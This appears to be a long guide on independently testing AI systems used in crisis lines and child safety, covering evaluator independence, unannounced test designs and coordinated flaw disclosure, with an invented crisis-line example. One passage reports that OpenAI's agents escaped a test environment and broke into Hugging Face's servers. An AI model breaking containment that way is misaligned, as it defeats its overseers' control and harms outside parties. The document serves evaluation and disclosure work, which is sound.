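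Chatbots have improved since. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a study by the non-profit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. Public tests, lawsuits and the companies' own work may have contributed to the improvement. But publicity doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Futurism's *Nearly Two Months After OpenAI Was Warned* found that ChatGPT still had a fault that Stanford researchers had reported publicly in June 2025.

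### How an agreement can weaken the evaluator

Evaluators who want more access than the public has must accept the AI developer's terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

**Payment.** An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. For example, a crisis line's funder could pay for the test.

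A financial tie can raise doubts about a test even when nobody commissioned it. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places in DistressBench. That doesn't show bias. Another Meta model came last, and a second panel of AI judges, none of them from Meta, ranked the same five models highest in the same order. But the leading model also wrote the longest replies, and it fell to seventh place when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, an adjustment they think probably goes too far. Readers who know about the stake will, and should, look more closely at choices such as whether to adjust for length.

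**Vetoes.** If the operator can block publication, a favourable result means much less. In the earlier 299-message test, a triage tool that really misses 1% of urgent messages has about a 5% chance of passing. If the operator hires ten evaluators in turn and can bury every failure, the chance that it ends up with at least one pass to publish is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Each evaluator in this example is honest and competent, but the operator has shopped for a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Evaluators could also register each test publicly before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that anyone can ask what happened to the other nine tests.

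Some secrecy is legitimate, particularly for callers' messages and for details that would help an abuser avoid detection. But a broad promise of confidentiality can restrict the evaluator for years, because if they later find a flaw as an ordinary user, the operator can claim they learned of it during the test. The contract should therefore list what is confidential and let the evaluator disclose everything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

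An operator can invite evaluators it expects to be lenient and stop inviting those who weren't. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. A safe harbor helps if the operator threatens to sue, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to be invited back. Evaluators can at least publish a list of what they asked to see and what the operator refused.

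Working without an agreement avoids all four problems, but it doesn't make the tester impartial. A campaign group benefits from alarming numbers, and a journalist needs a story. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's own researchers decided which replies were harmful. Outside tests need the same scrutiny as commissioned ones of who chose the prompts, who judged the replies, and whether anyone else can repeat the work.

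### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on the company's employees to answer questions frankly. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily that frankness can be lost.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In early October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

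The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally. He said the company didn't specify what he had said or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

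OpenAI's account is different. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They praised the three researchers' work and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them. An earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post critical of the company, said the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

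The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't check the allegation. That practice is normal and also protects employees. Korbak says he got nothing in writing, so he can't easily prove his side.

An operator has good reason to act against an employee who hands over callers' conversations or customers' data. But employees who don't know where the limit is will tell the evaluator less, even if the operator never meant to silence them. A scope agreement could reduce this problem. It should name the employees who may talk to the evaluator, list what they may share, and protect them from discipline for anything they share within those limits. It should also provide a channel that keeps a record both sides can consult if a dispute arises. At Tidewater, the invented crisis line, such an agreement could let the vendor's duty engineer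 discuss thresholds and error logs freely, but not other customers.

### Designs between secrecy and full notice

Most compromises involve giving notice of a test to the people who might need to stop it, but not to those who would prepare for it. This is possible because they are not necessarily the same people.

#### A control team

Unannounced testing is most developed in banking. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial institutions with simulated cyberattacks. Hired testers imitate real criminals and attack the bank's live systems. A small control team at the bank knows about the test and can stop it, but the employees who defend the systems don't. Test managers at a public authority oversee the work and check its scope. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together. EU law now requires some financial firms to undergo similar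 tests, normally at least every three years.

A crisis line could copy most of this. The control team keeps the test safe while counsellors behave as they normally would, though a charity with six employees can't easily hide a test from most of them. The control team does less to protect the evaluator's independence, because it belongs to the operator and could quietly add staff or lower a threshold. In TIBER-EU the authority guards against that, and a crisis line would need an outsider in the same role, perhaps its main funder. TIBER-EU also isn't designed to inform the public, since banks don't publish the detailed results.

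#### Consent to a window

The operator can agree to a test within a set period without knowing the date. Tidewater's agreement allows live conversations on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays in March and April 2027, which gives 27 possible days. The ten conversations need at least three of those days.

Suppose Tidewater's managers wanted to look good and could afford extra counsellors on five of the 27 days. If the evaluator picked three days at random, the chance that all three fell on well-staffed days would be

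$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{27}{3}} = \frac{10}{2925} \approx 0.3\%$$

The chance that at least one did would still be 47%. To catch this, the evaluator can ask afterwards for the staff rota, the threshold settings and the daily waiting times for the whole window. If the test days look unusual, the results don't represent normal service. The same check works on a fully announced test and takes almost no effort.

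A testing window alone isn't safe, because the shift supervisor has to watch the queue during each test conversation. The evaluator can phone the supervisor a few minutes beforehand, as people do before a test call to 911. This gives the supervisor time to refuse if the line is busy, but not to bring in more staff.

#### A third party that holds the notice

The evaluator could instead file the plan with a regulator or another trusted body, which tells the operator only after the test or in an emergency. If the operator mistakes the test for an attack, that body can confirm who is responsible. The evaluator can also prove that the plan predates the results.

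This would suit secret tests of public chatbots but not tests of a crisis line, because the third party can't see the line's queue. For child-safety platforms, a clearinghouse could in theory hold the list of test accounts and discard reports about them, but an abuser could exploit these accounts like any others that are exempt from reporting.

If no suitable body exists, the evaluator can publish a hash of the plan, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the plan's contents. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. This proves what the evaluator intended to do, but not that they did it.

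#### Standing permission

An operator can also let evaluators test at any time within published limits. The operator then has no test date to prepare for and can control who takes part only through the rules it has written. This may be the best arrangement available for a chatbot.

Separate evaluators testing the same staffed line can each follow the rules and still cause harm together. If the rules allowed each evaluator one test an hour, two evaluators unaware of each other would use up all the spare capacity of the busy line in the earlier example. The operator would need a shared booking system that hands out slots and closes when the queue grows. The system could keep bookings hidden from managers.

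#### Public test, secret questions

As a different compromise, Scale AI is releasing half of its 718 conversations and keeping the other half private, so developers know about the test but can't easily train their models to pass it. It will score a developer's model on the private half on request. However, if a model answers the private questions through its developer's API, the developer could in principle find them in its logs. Keeping questions private also doesn't protect measures such as waiting times, which depend on staffing rather than the questions' content.

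### What helpline research can offer

Researchers have studied crisis calls for two decades, usually using real calls rather than invented ones. Trail, Baptiste and colleagues describe the main methods in *Conducting research in crisis helpline settings*. Some researchers analyse recordings, some ask counsellors to report on each call, and others use silent monitoring, in which a researcher listens to a real call without taking part.

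Trail and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of a helpline intervention, which Gould and colleagues published in 2013. The trial used silent monitoring. Listeners rated how callers seemed by the end of the call, without knowing which counsellors had taken a particular course in suicide intervention. Callers whose counsellors had taken the course seemed less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed.

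An evaluator can also listen to real calls to find out how counsellors treat people whom a triage tool has ranked as urgent. Listening adds nobody to the queue, and the callers' distress is real. This removes much of the need for unmarked tests, but not all of it, because a listener can't choose what callers say and may wait months for a rare kind of emergency. The operator also has to know about the listening, since it controls the phone lines.

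Counsellors can misjudge callers too. Trail and colleagues cite a study in which up to 12% of callers classified as non-suicidal reported suicidal thoughts at a later follow-up. Some of those thoughts may have begun after the call, but if others were present and went unmentioned, an evaluator who treats the counsellor's notes as accurate would score the tool as correct for ranking those callers low.

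The main ethical problem is consent. A suicidal caller may not be able to give it properly, and Trail and colleagues argue that asking at the start of a call could put the person at risk. They propose that ethics committees waive consent at that stage, and that researchers ask at the end, once the caller is safe, before collecting information about the outcome. Australian rules allow a waiver only if the research carries no more than low risk, its benefits justify any risk, asking for consent is impracticable, and privacy is sufficiently protected. Emergency medicine offers a precedent. One review found that 8.8% of prominent trials published between 2014 and 2018 had not obtained consent in advance, and about two-thirds of those involved emergency treatment. Trail and colleagues had a stake in the answer because they were planning a trial with Lifeline Australia, but they would give every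 participant at least the helpline's usual care.

The argument for silent monitoring without consent doesn't transfer easily to simulated callers. A silently monitored caller gets the same help as anyone else, but in a simulated call the evaluator deceives the counsellor and puts at risk real callers who are waiting and have no part in the research. On a busy night, that risk may well be more than low. It is also practicable to ask counsellors for consent. A crisis line can ask them months ahead whether they accept occasional unannounced tests, and promise to tell them afterwards which conversation was simulated.

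However, a counsellor who knows about the tests may start to doubt real callers. If Tidewater received 12 contacts an hour through March and April, its ten test conversations would be about one in every 1,750 contacts, so a counsellor who suspected a test would almost always be wrong. The crisis line should explain this when it asks counsellors for consent.

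## Reporting a flaw, fixing it and publishing it

An evaluator who finds a flaw has to get the details quickly to the people who can repair it, without giving them to people who would exploit it. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, with a private report first and publication later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has written a widely used handbook on this method, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It covers reporting, checking, ranking, repairing and publishing flaws, and then getting the repair installed.

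Suppose that on 9 March 2027 the university team runs its 628 urgent messages through the copy of Tidewater's triage tool. The tool marks 19 of them as ordinary, when the agreed limit was two. Eighteen of the 19 open with an apology, such as "sorry to bother you". Of the 628 messages, 60 open that way, so the tool misses 30% of the apologetic messages and one of the other 568. Tidewater's live line runs the same version, so people who apologise are probably waiting too long.

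### Saving the evidence

The evaluator should first take a few minutes to save the messages, their scores, the version, the threshold and the time of each run. A hosted system can change without notice, although Marlow, the vendor, has agreed to keep a copy of version 4.2.

Some evidence is illegal or wrong to keep. If a test produces CSAM, the evaluator follows the agreed plan for such accidents and notes only the time, account and model, so the operator can find the file in its own records. The same kind of note is enough if a test exposes a real caller's conversation.

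### What a flaw report contains

*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report for AI, disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected. The paper argues for these changes but doesn't test them. Longpre and Appel, who both co-wrote it, list the report form's contents in a summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

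A year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described a working website for such reports. The researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. The website's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the ones that fit their case.

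| Field | 2025 proposal | FLARE-AI | Entry for the invented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Required | Required | Marlow triage 4.2, threshold 0.30, test copy |
| Time | Required | Required | 9 March 2027, 10:50 |
| Description | Required | Required | Marks some urgent messages as ordinary if they open with an apology |
| Type and impact | Tags that help set priorities | Required | Missed emergencies; callers at risk of suicide wait longer |
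| Steps to reproduce | Required | Optional | Add an apology to 100 urgent messages that the tool ranked correctly |
| Failure rate | Recommended for flaws in a model's output | Optional | 31 of the 100 become ordinary |
| Policy violated | Required | Optional | Tidewater's rule that urgent callers come first |

The report should be required to include the failure rate. One missed message might be chance, but if 100 messages all pass without an apology and 31 of them fail when one is added, the apology is clearly the cause. The report should also state whether the evaluator has published anything or plans to. Recipients told the FLARE-AI team that they need this information to set priorities, yet only two of the 12 systems had a question about it.

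Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems that came up. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

It may also be the wrong route for some child-safety findings. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on CSAM. FLARE-AI has a screening question about it, and a reporter who answers yes can't continue and is directed to the authorities. This stops people from attaching illegal images, but it could also stop a report that a classifier misses such images, even if the report contains only numbers. An evaluator with that finding should go straight to the operator. Some child-safety experts had suggested a second, restricted report for these cases, with fixed fields and no free text.

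### Findings that cannot wait

The Tidewater team should phone before writing any of this down. Most software flaws do no harm until an attacker uses them, but a triage flaw can harm callers during ordinary use. The same goes for a classifier that is reporting innocent people to the police, or a server that is sending real reports to a test system.

Software policies do set shorter deadlines for urgent flaws. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, cuts its deadline from 90 days to seven if someone is already exploiting a flaw. Google explains that each extra day lets attackers compromise more devices. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to tell regulators within two days about serious incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code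 of Practice*. Both deadlines are too long for a crisis line, which needs to act within the hour.

The obvious response is to switch the tool off, but that can make things worse. Take the busy line from the earlier queue model, where ten counsellors receive 18 contacts an hour and the tool marks four of them as urgent. The operator could instead lower the threshold so that the tool marks seven an hour as urgent:

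| Response | Mean wait, urgent callers the tool already catches | Mean wait, urgent callers it was missing | Mean wait, ordinary callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Switch off the ranking | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Lower the threshold | 3.1 minutes | 3.1 minutes, if it now catches them | 31 minutes |

Switching off the ranking shortens the missed callers' wait by five minutes but lengthens the wait for other urgent callers by more than 17. Lowering the threshold helps the missed callers far more, but ordinary callers wait about six minutes longer. The evaluator can help choose the new threshold by using the saved scores to count how many of the missed messages each setting would have caught.

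A supervisor can also read the waiting messages, and the operator can call in more counsellors. The operator should then run the past few days' messages through the new setting to find people the tool missed, and have a clinician decide whether to contact them. Similarly, a platform with a faulty child-safety classifier can return to the previous version, send more borderline files to moderators, or pause automatic bans.

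None of this requires publication. Callers can't repair a triage tool, so a public warning on the first day would do little for them. If the operator refuses to act, the evaluator should contact the operator's funder or regulator the same day, and a public warning becomes easier to justify.

### Confirming and ranking the flaw

The operator should acknowledge the report within a day or two and name the person handling it. Many companies make no such promise. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Among policies that mention AI flaws, 65% commit the company to a response time, compared with 31% of the rest.

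Next, the vendor tries to reproduce the flaw. This is easy with Tidewater's tool, which gives the same message the same score every time. Chatbots are harder because their answers vary from run to run, which the Frontier Model Forum calls unavoidable. If a chatbot fails to offer a hotline in one run out of 20, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure, by the same calculation as for the triage tests, and might honestly conclude that there is no flaw. The engineer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The evaluator should therefore report how many runs failed out of how many, and the vendor should do at least as many runs before closing the case. Piao and colleagues found five vendors whose policies exclude some AI flaws for lack of reproducibility. Such a rule could exclude a chatbot that fails one suicidal user in 20, though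 it is reasonable for software that either crashes or doesn't.

Vendors also rank flaws by severity, often with scales designed for break-ins. One policy in the study excludes AI flaws with "no measurable security impact", which would cover a triage tool that leaves suicidal people at the back of a queue. A better measure is how many people the flaw affects and what happens to them. If Tidewater receives 288 contacts a day, two in nine are urgent, and a tenth of those open with an apology, then the flaw affects about

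$$288 \times \tfrac{2}{9} \times 0.1 \times 0.31 \approx 2$$

people a day. How much it hurts them depends on the queue. On the busy line they wait 25 minutes instead of 2.5. If the same line has only 12 contacts an hour, they wait less than a minute. An operator that ranks the flaw on a quiet morning could easily underestimate it.

### Repairing and retesting

A software engineer can often point to the line of code that caused a flaw and show that it is gone, but a flaw in a model can't be traced to a line of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the security community to expect slower and imperfect repairs for machine learning, with more of the burden falling on users. On a crisis line, for example, Tidewater's staff may have to read extra messages for weeks while Marlow retrains its model.

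Repairs commonly go wrong in two ways. The vendor may train the model on the messages in the report, so that it passes those but still fails on new ones. The repair may also cause new failures, because a model trained to give more weight to apologies may give less weight to something else. The evaluator should therefore write new messages for the retest, include the full range of urgent messages as well as the apologetic ones, and check how many ordinary messages the new version marks as urgent.

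The parties should also decide in advance what counts as a fix. Using the earlier table of sample sizes, they could require no more than one miss in 473 new apologetic messages, and no more than two in 628 urgent messages of all kinds. Each result would be evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Without an agreed limit, Marlow could call the flaw fixed when the miss rate had fallen from 31% to 10%.

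### How long software embargoes last

An embargo is the agreed period in which nobody publishes a reported flaw. The main policies in force differ by a factor of almost three:

| Organisation | Normal embargo | If someone is exploiting the flaw | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, whether or not a repair exists | Probably shorter | Negotiable |
| Project Zero | 90 days; if the vendor repairs the flaw in time, details follow 30 days after the repair | 7 days for the repair | 14 days on request, or 3 if exploited |
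| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes 45 days as a tough deadline for a large organisation. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor repairs a flaw on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 77, so that people have 30 days to install the repair. The security company VulnCheck sets out its terms in its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

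Deadlines seem to make vendors faster. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have improved for other reasons too.

A broader review supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 50 days over much of that period. Vendors may be using most of the time they get, which would favor short deadlines. But the comparison covers different products, and the medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed.

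### Why embargoes fit AI poorly

Embargoes are meant to keep a flaw secret until the vendor releases a repair and users install it. A flaw in an AI system may never be fully repaired. OpenAI has described model safety issues as unsuited to bug bounties because it cannot fix them directly, and Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. An embargo that ends only when the flaw is gone could therefore last forever. The parties can avoid this by agreeing to end the embargo when the measured failure rate falls to an agreed level, and by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish anyway.

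The bigger difference is the embargo's purpose. An embargo keeps a method away from attackers, but hardly anyone gains from learning how to be ranked *too low* by a crisis line. An embargo on the Tidewater flaw therefore mainly gives other crisis lines time to protect their callers, and it can be short. With a flaw in a grooming detector, however, an abuser could use the details on the day they came out. The evaluator may need to withhold the method even after the repair, since the repair may be incomplete and other platforms may run similar detectors.

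The embargo must also never delay the interim measures. If Tidewater did nothing for 90 days, the tool would misrank about 180 urgent messages.

### Telling several parties at once

If Marlow sells the same model to a dozen crisis lines, a report to Tidewater alone protects only one of them. An evaluator often can't tell who else uses a model. Marlow knows and should warn its customers, but it may prefer not to. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may not know whether to report a flaw to the company that runs an app or to the one that supplies its model. They want app companies either to forward reports or to say whose model they use.

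Software has the same problem, which Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, calls the upstream patch gap. A supplier has finished a repair, but the companies that build on its product haven't yet passed it on to users. To address this, Project Zero publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the supplier, the product, the date and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis describes it as an alert that doesn't show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Project Zero was still adding notices to its *Reporting Transparency* page in late 2026.

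Longpre and colleagues wanted a more ambitious system for AI. Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive each report, send it to every developer, host and agency concerned, set the embargo before the public is told of the flaw, and handle requests for more time.

No such centre exists yet, but FLARE-AI and CERT/CC now do part of its job. A reporter can use FLARE-AI to send one report to several recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and the university's AI security team then review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. CERT/CC's policy also allows it to give details before publication to vendors and others who can help with a solution, and to critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk.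 However, CERT/CC may decline a case based on its scope, its severity and how much CERT/CC can add. Its experience is in software security, so it might well decline a report about apologetic callers, and a national association of crisis lines would know better whom to warn about such a flaw.

Telling more organisations about a flaw also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking, a flaw shared with two of them stays secret 96% of the time, but one shared with 40 stays secret only 45% of the time. This risk matters little for the Tidewater flaw but a great deal for a flaw in a grooming detector. The evaluator can reduce it by sending most recipients a version of the report that lets them protect users but doesn't explain how the failure works.

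### What each audience should receive

*What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, distinguishes between sharing with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the system's developers or owners. Evaluators should be as open as they can by default. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous data, attack methods, and test questions that developers could train on.

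UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance among several pieces by members of an international network of AI institutes, and describes it as "a case for maximum transparency". The Canadian authors had language models and risks such as weapons and cyberattacks in mind. Their three audiences suit protective systems too, with other operators added to the middle group:

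| Audience | What they receive | Triage flaw | Grooming detector flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and vendor | Everything except illegal material and private data | All messages, scores and logs | All invented conversations, scores and logs |
| Other operators at risk, regulators | Product, versions, severity, interim measures and a way to check | The 100 pairs of messages, to run on their own copies | Advice to send certain cases to moderators; the vendor runs the check for them |
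| Public | Purpose, failure rate, consequences, dates, repair and who paid | All of that, including the effect of apologies | Overall failure rate, without the kind of conversation that the detector missed |

The published failure rate needs a confidence interval, which ISED wants in almost all evaluations. In ISED's example, the interval is 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. For the 31 failures in 100 apologetic messages, it is 23% to 41%. The evaluator should add that the messages were invented, so the rate among real callers could fall outside that interval.

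Publishing a failure rate can itself help abusers avoid detection. If an evaluator announced that a detector missed 40% of grooming conversations in a named language, abusers would know which language to use. The evaluator should publish the overall rate first and withhold the rates for each language until retests show that the gap has closed. Parents who speak that language have an interest in knowing sooner. The operator could partly address their concern by having moderators review conversations in that language in the meantime, but the parents would still be relying on a system they had no way to judge.

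### Whom secrecy protects

Critics of private reporting argue that it protects the operator more than the user. If a flaw stays secret, the vendor can keep selling the product and has less reason to fix it, and people whom the tool missed may never find out why nobody answered. Longpre, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal, says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that reports now tend either to disappear into a developer's inbox or to become a public shaming on social media, and that neither reliably gets the flaw fixed.

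CERT/CC makes the related point that, without responsible disclosure, people who find software flaws often feel they have to publish them to force a repair. Publishing them exposes users to the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent.

The usual objection to publication is that it can hurt the people the system protects. Publishing a method for evading a grooming detector plainly can. With a crisis line, the fear is that people in danger will read about the flaw and decide not to write to it. That is plausible, but the argument also suits operators that want to avoid embarrassment, and it needs better evidence than they usually offer.

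Both sides are right about different details. An abuser gains nothing from knowing when a flaw was reported, how many days the vendor took to respond, or that an independent retest failed, so keeping those details secret protects only the company. But an evaluator should be willing to withhold details that would let someone avoid detection, even for years. Project Zero's early notices show that the two kinds of detail can be separated. A crisis line could use the same kind of notice, but it should wait until the interim measures work and say clearly that the line is open and people should keep writing.

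### What the operator may do before publication

The contract should settle the operator's role before anyone knows the results. The four common terms give it increasing control:

| The operator may | What can go wrong | A fair limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Very little | The reply appears beside the findings, unedited |
| Correct facts | It disputes conclusions and calls them errors | Two weeks, with an outsider to decide |
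| Delay | Repeated extensions | One extension, only with a date for the repair |
| Veto | The public never learns of the flaw | Only for personal data and methods of evasion |

CERT/CC already publishes vendors' statements alongside its own notes, even when the vendors disagree with it. Every contract should give the operator the same right to have its statement published alongside the findings, so that readers can judge for themselves.

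The right to correct facts is also worth granting because evaluators make mistakes, but the two sides need someone to decide what counts as a fact. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process designed for AI flaws to replace the usual ad hoc arrangements. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, organisers tried such a process, with an independent panel to settle disputes over reported flaws. A crisis line can't convene a panel for every disagreement, but the outside lawyer named in Tidewater's agreement could ask a statistician.

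Project Zero's 14-day extension is a good model for delaying publication because a vendor gets it only if it expects to fix the flaw within that time. A vendor that says only that it is working on the problem does not get the extension.

A general veto undermines the evaluator's independence, and some evaluators won't accept one. VulnCheck, for example, refuses to join programmes that prohibit publication. An evaluator can also agree to a veto by accident, since a company's reporting programme may include a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC advises people to check for one before sending a report. A small charity writing its own terms can start from the sample clauses in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates*.

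### When the operator does not answer

Many reports get no reply. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws. According to *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), when researchers tried to report that links in text messages leaked personal data, they got no response for 132 web domains and couldn't reach anyone for another 27. Although they sent detailed instructions and supporting evidence with each report, one provider took theirs for a scam because it had received so many fake bug reports.

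*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) is more encouraging. It followed 53 flaws in software that connects AI models to other tools. Developers ignored only three, though they replied about another nine without fixing them. How people send reports may also matter. *SoK* found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. An evaluator with one serious finding should write to a named person rather than send the same email to many crisis lines.

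If nobody answers, the evaluator should try a second contact and then a phone call. If the operator still doesn't respond, the evaluator should then approach the vendor, or the operator's funder or regulator. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* offers help with reaching an unresponsive vendor and notes that some reporters publish after giving notice. CERT/CC counts its own 45 days from the first attempt at contact, so a company can't gain time by not replying.

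If a platform ignores a report about its grooming detector, the evaluator can disclose that the detector has a serious flaw, how often it fails and how long the platform has known. But publishing how to evade the detector would put the children who use the platform at risk. Outside bodies can sometimes get a problem removed, as happened after Mark Russo reported the NudeNet images.

### A worked timeline

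Annex B of Tidewater's agreement could use Project Zero's disclosure periods. The university publishes 30 days after a repair passes the retest, or 90 days after the report if no repair has passed by then. Tidewater and Marlow get two weeks to comment and correct facts, and can veto only the publication of personal data.

| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 March, 10:50 | 0 | The team sees the misses, saves the evidence, and phones Tidewater's shift supervisor and Marlow's duty engineer. |
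| 11:30 | 0 | Tidewater lowers the urgent threshold from 0.30 to 0.15, which would have caught 15 of the 18 missed apologetic messages. A supervisor starts reading the waiting messages. |
| 17:00 | 0 | The team sends the written report, with the 100 pairs. |
| Wednesday 10 March | 1 | Marlow acknowledges the report. Tidewater checks recent messages for people the tool missed. |
| Friday 12 March | 3 | Marlow reproduces the flaw, gives it the highest severity and warns its other customers. |
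| Tuesday 16 March | 7 | The university publishes a short notice with the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It adds that the line is open and a safeguard is in place. |
| Tuesday 30 March | 21 | Version 4.3 misses one of 473 new apologetic messages, but nine of 628 urgent messages of all kinds. Most of the nine are very short. It fails the retest. |
| Tuesday 20 April | 42 | Version 4.4 passes both tests on new messages and marks no more ordinary messages as urgent than version 4.2 did. |
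| Thursday 22 April | 44 | Version 4.4 goes live for all customers. Tidewater restores the old threshold. |
| Monday 26 April | 48 | The team sends its draft to Tidewater and Marlow. |
| Monday 10 May | 62 | Marlow corrects a date and disputes the failure rate. The outside lawyer consults a statistician and lets the rate stand. |
| Monday 24 May | 76 | The university publishes, with Marlow's reply. The 30 days ended on a Saturday. |

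The first 40 minutes matter most. At two people a day, the original setting would have misranked almost 90 urgent messages before version 4.4 arrived. The lower threshold would misrank about 14, and the supervisor who reads the queue should catch some of those. Version 4.3 would have seemed to fix the flaw if the team had retested only the apologetic messages.

If Marlow had not produced a working repair, the university would have published on Monday 7 June, day 90, and Tidewater would have had to choose between running the tool at the lower threshold and replacing it. If the tool had been a grooming detector, the dates could have stayed the same, but the team would have left the conversations the detector failed on out of the May publication and described the flaw to other platforms only in general terms.
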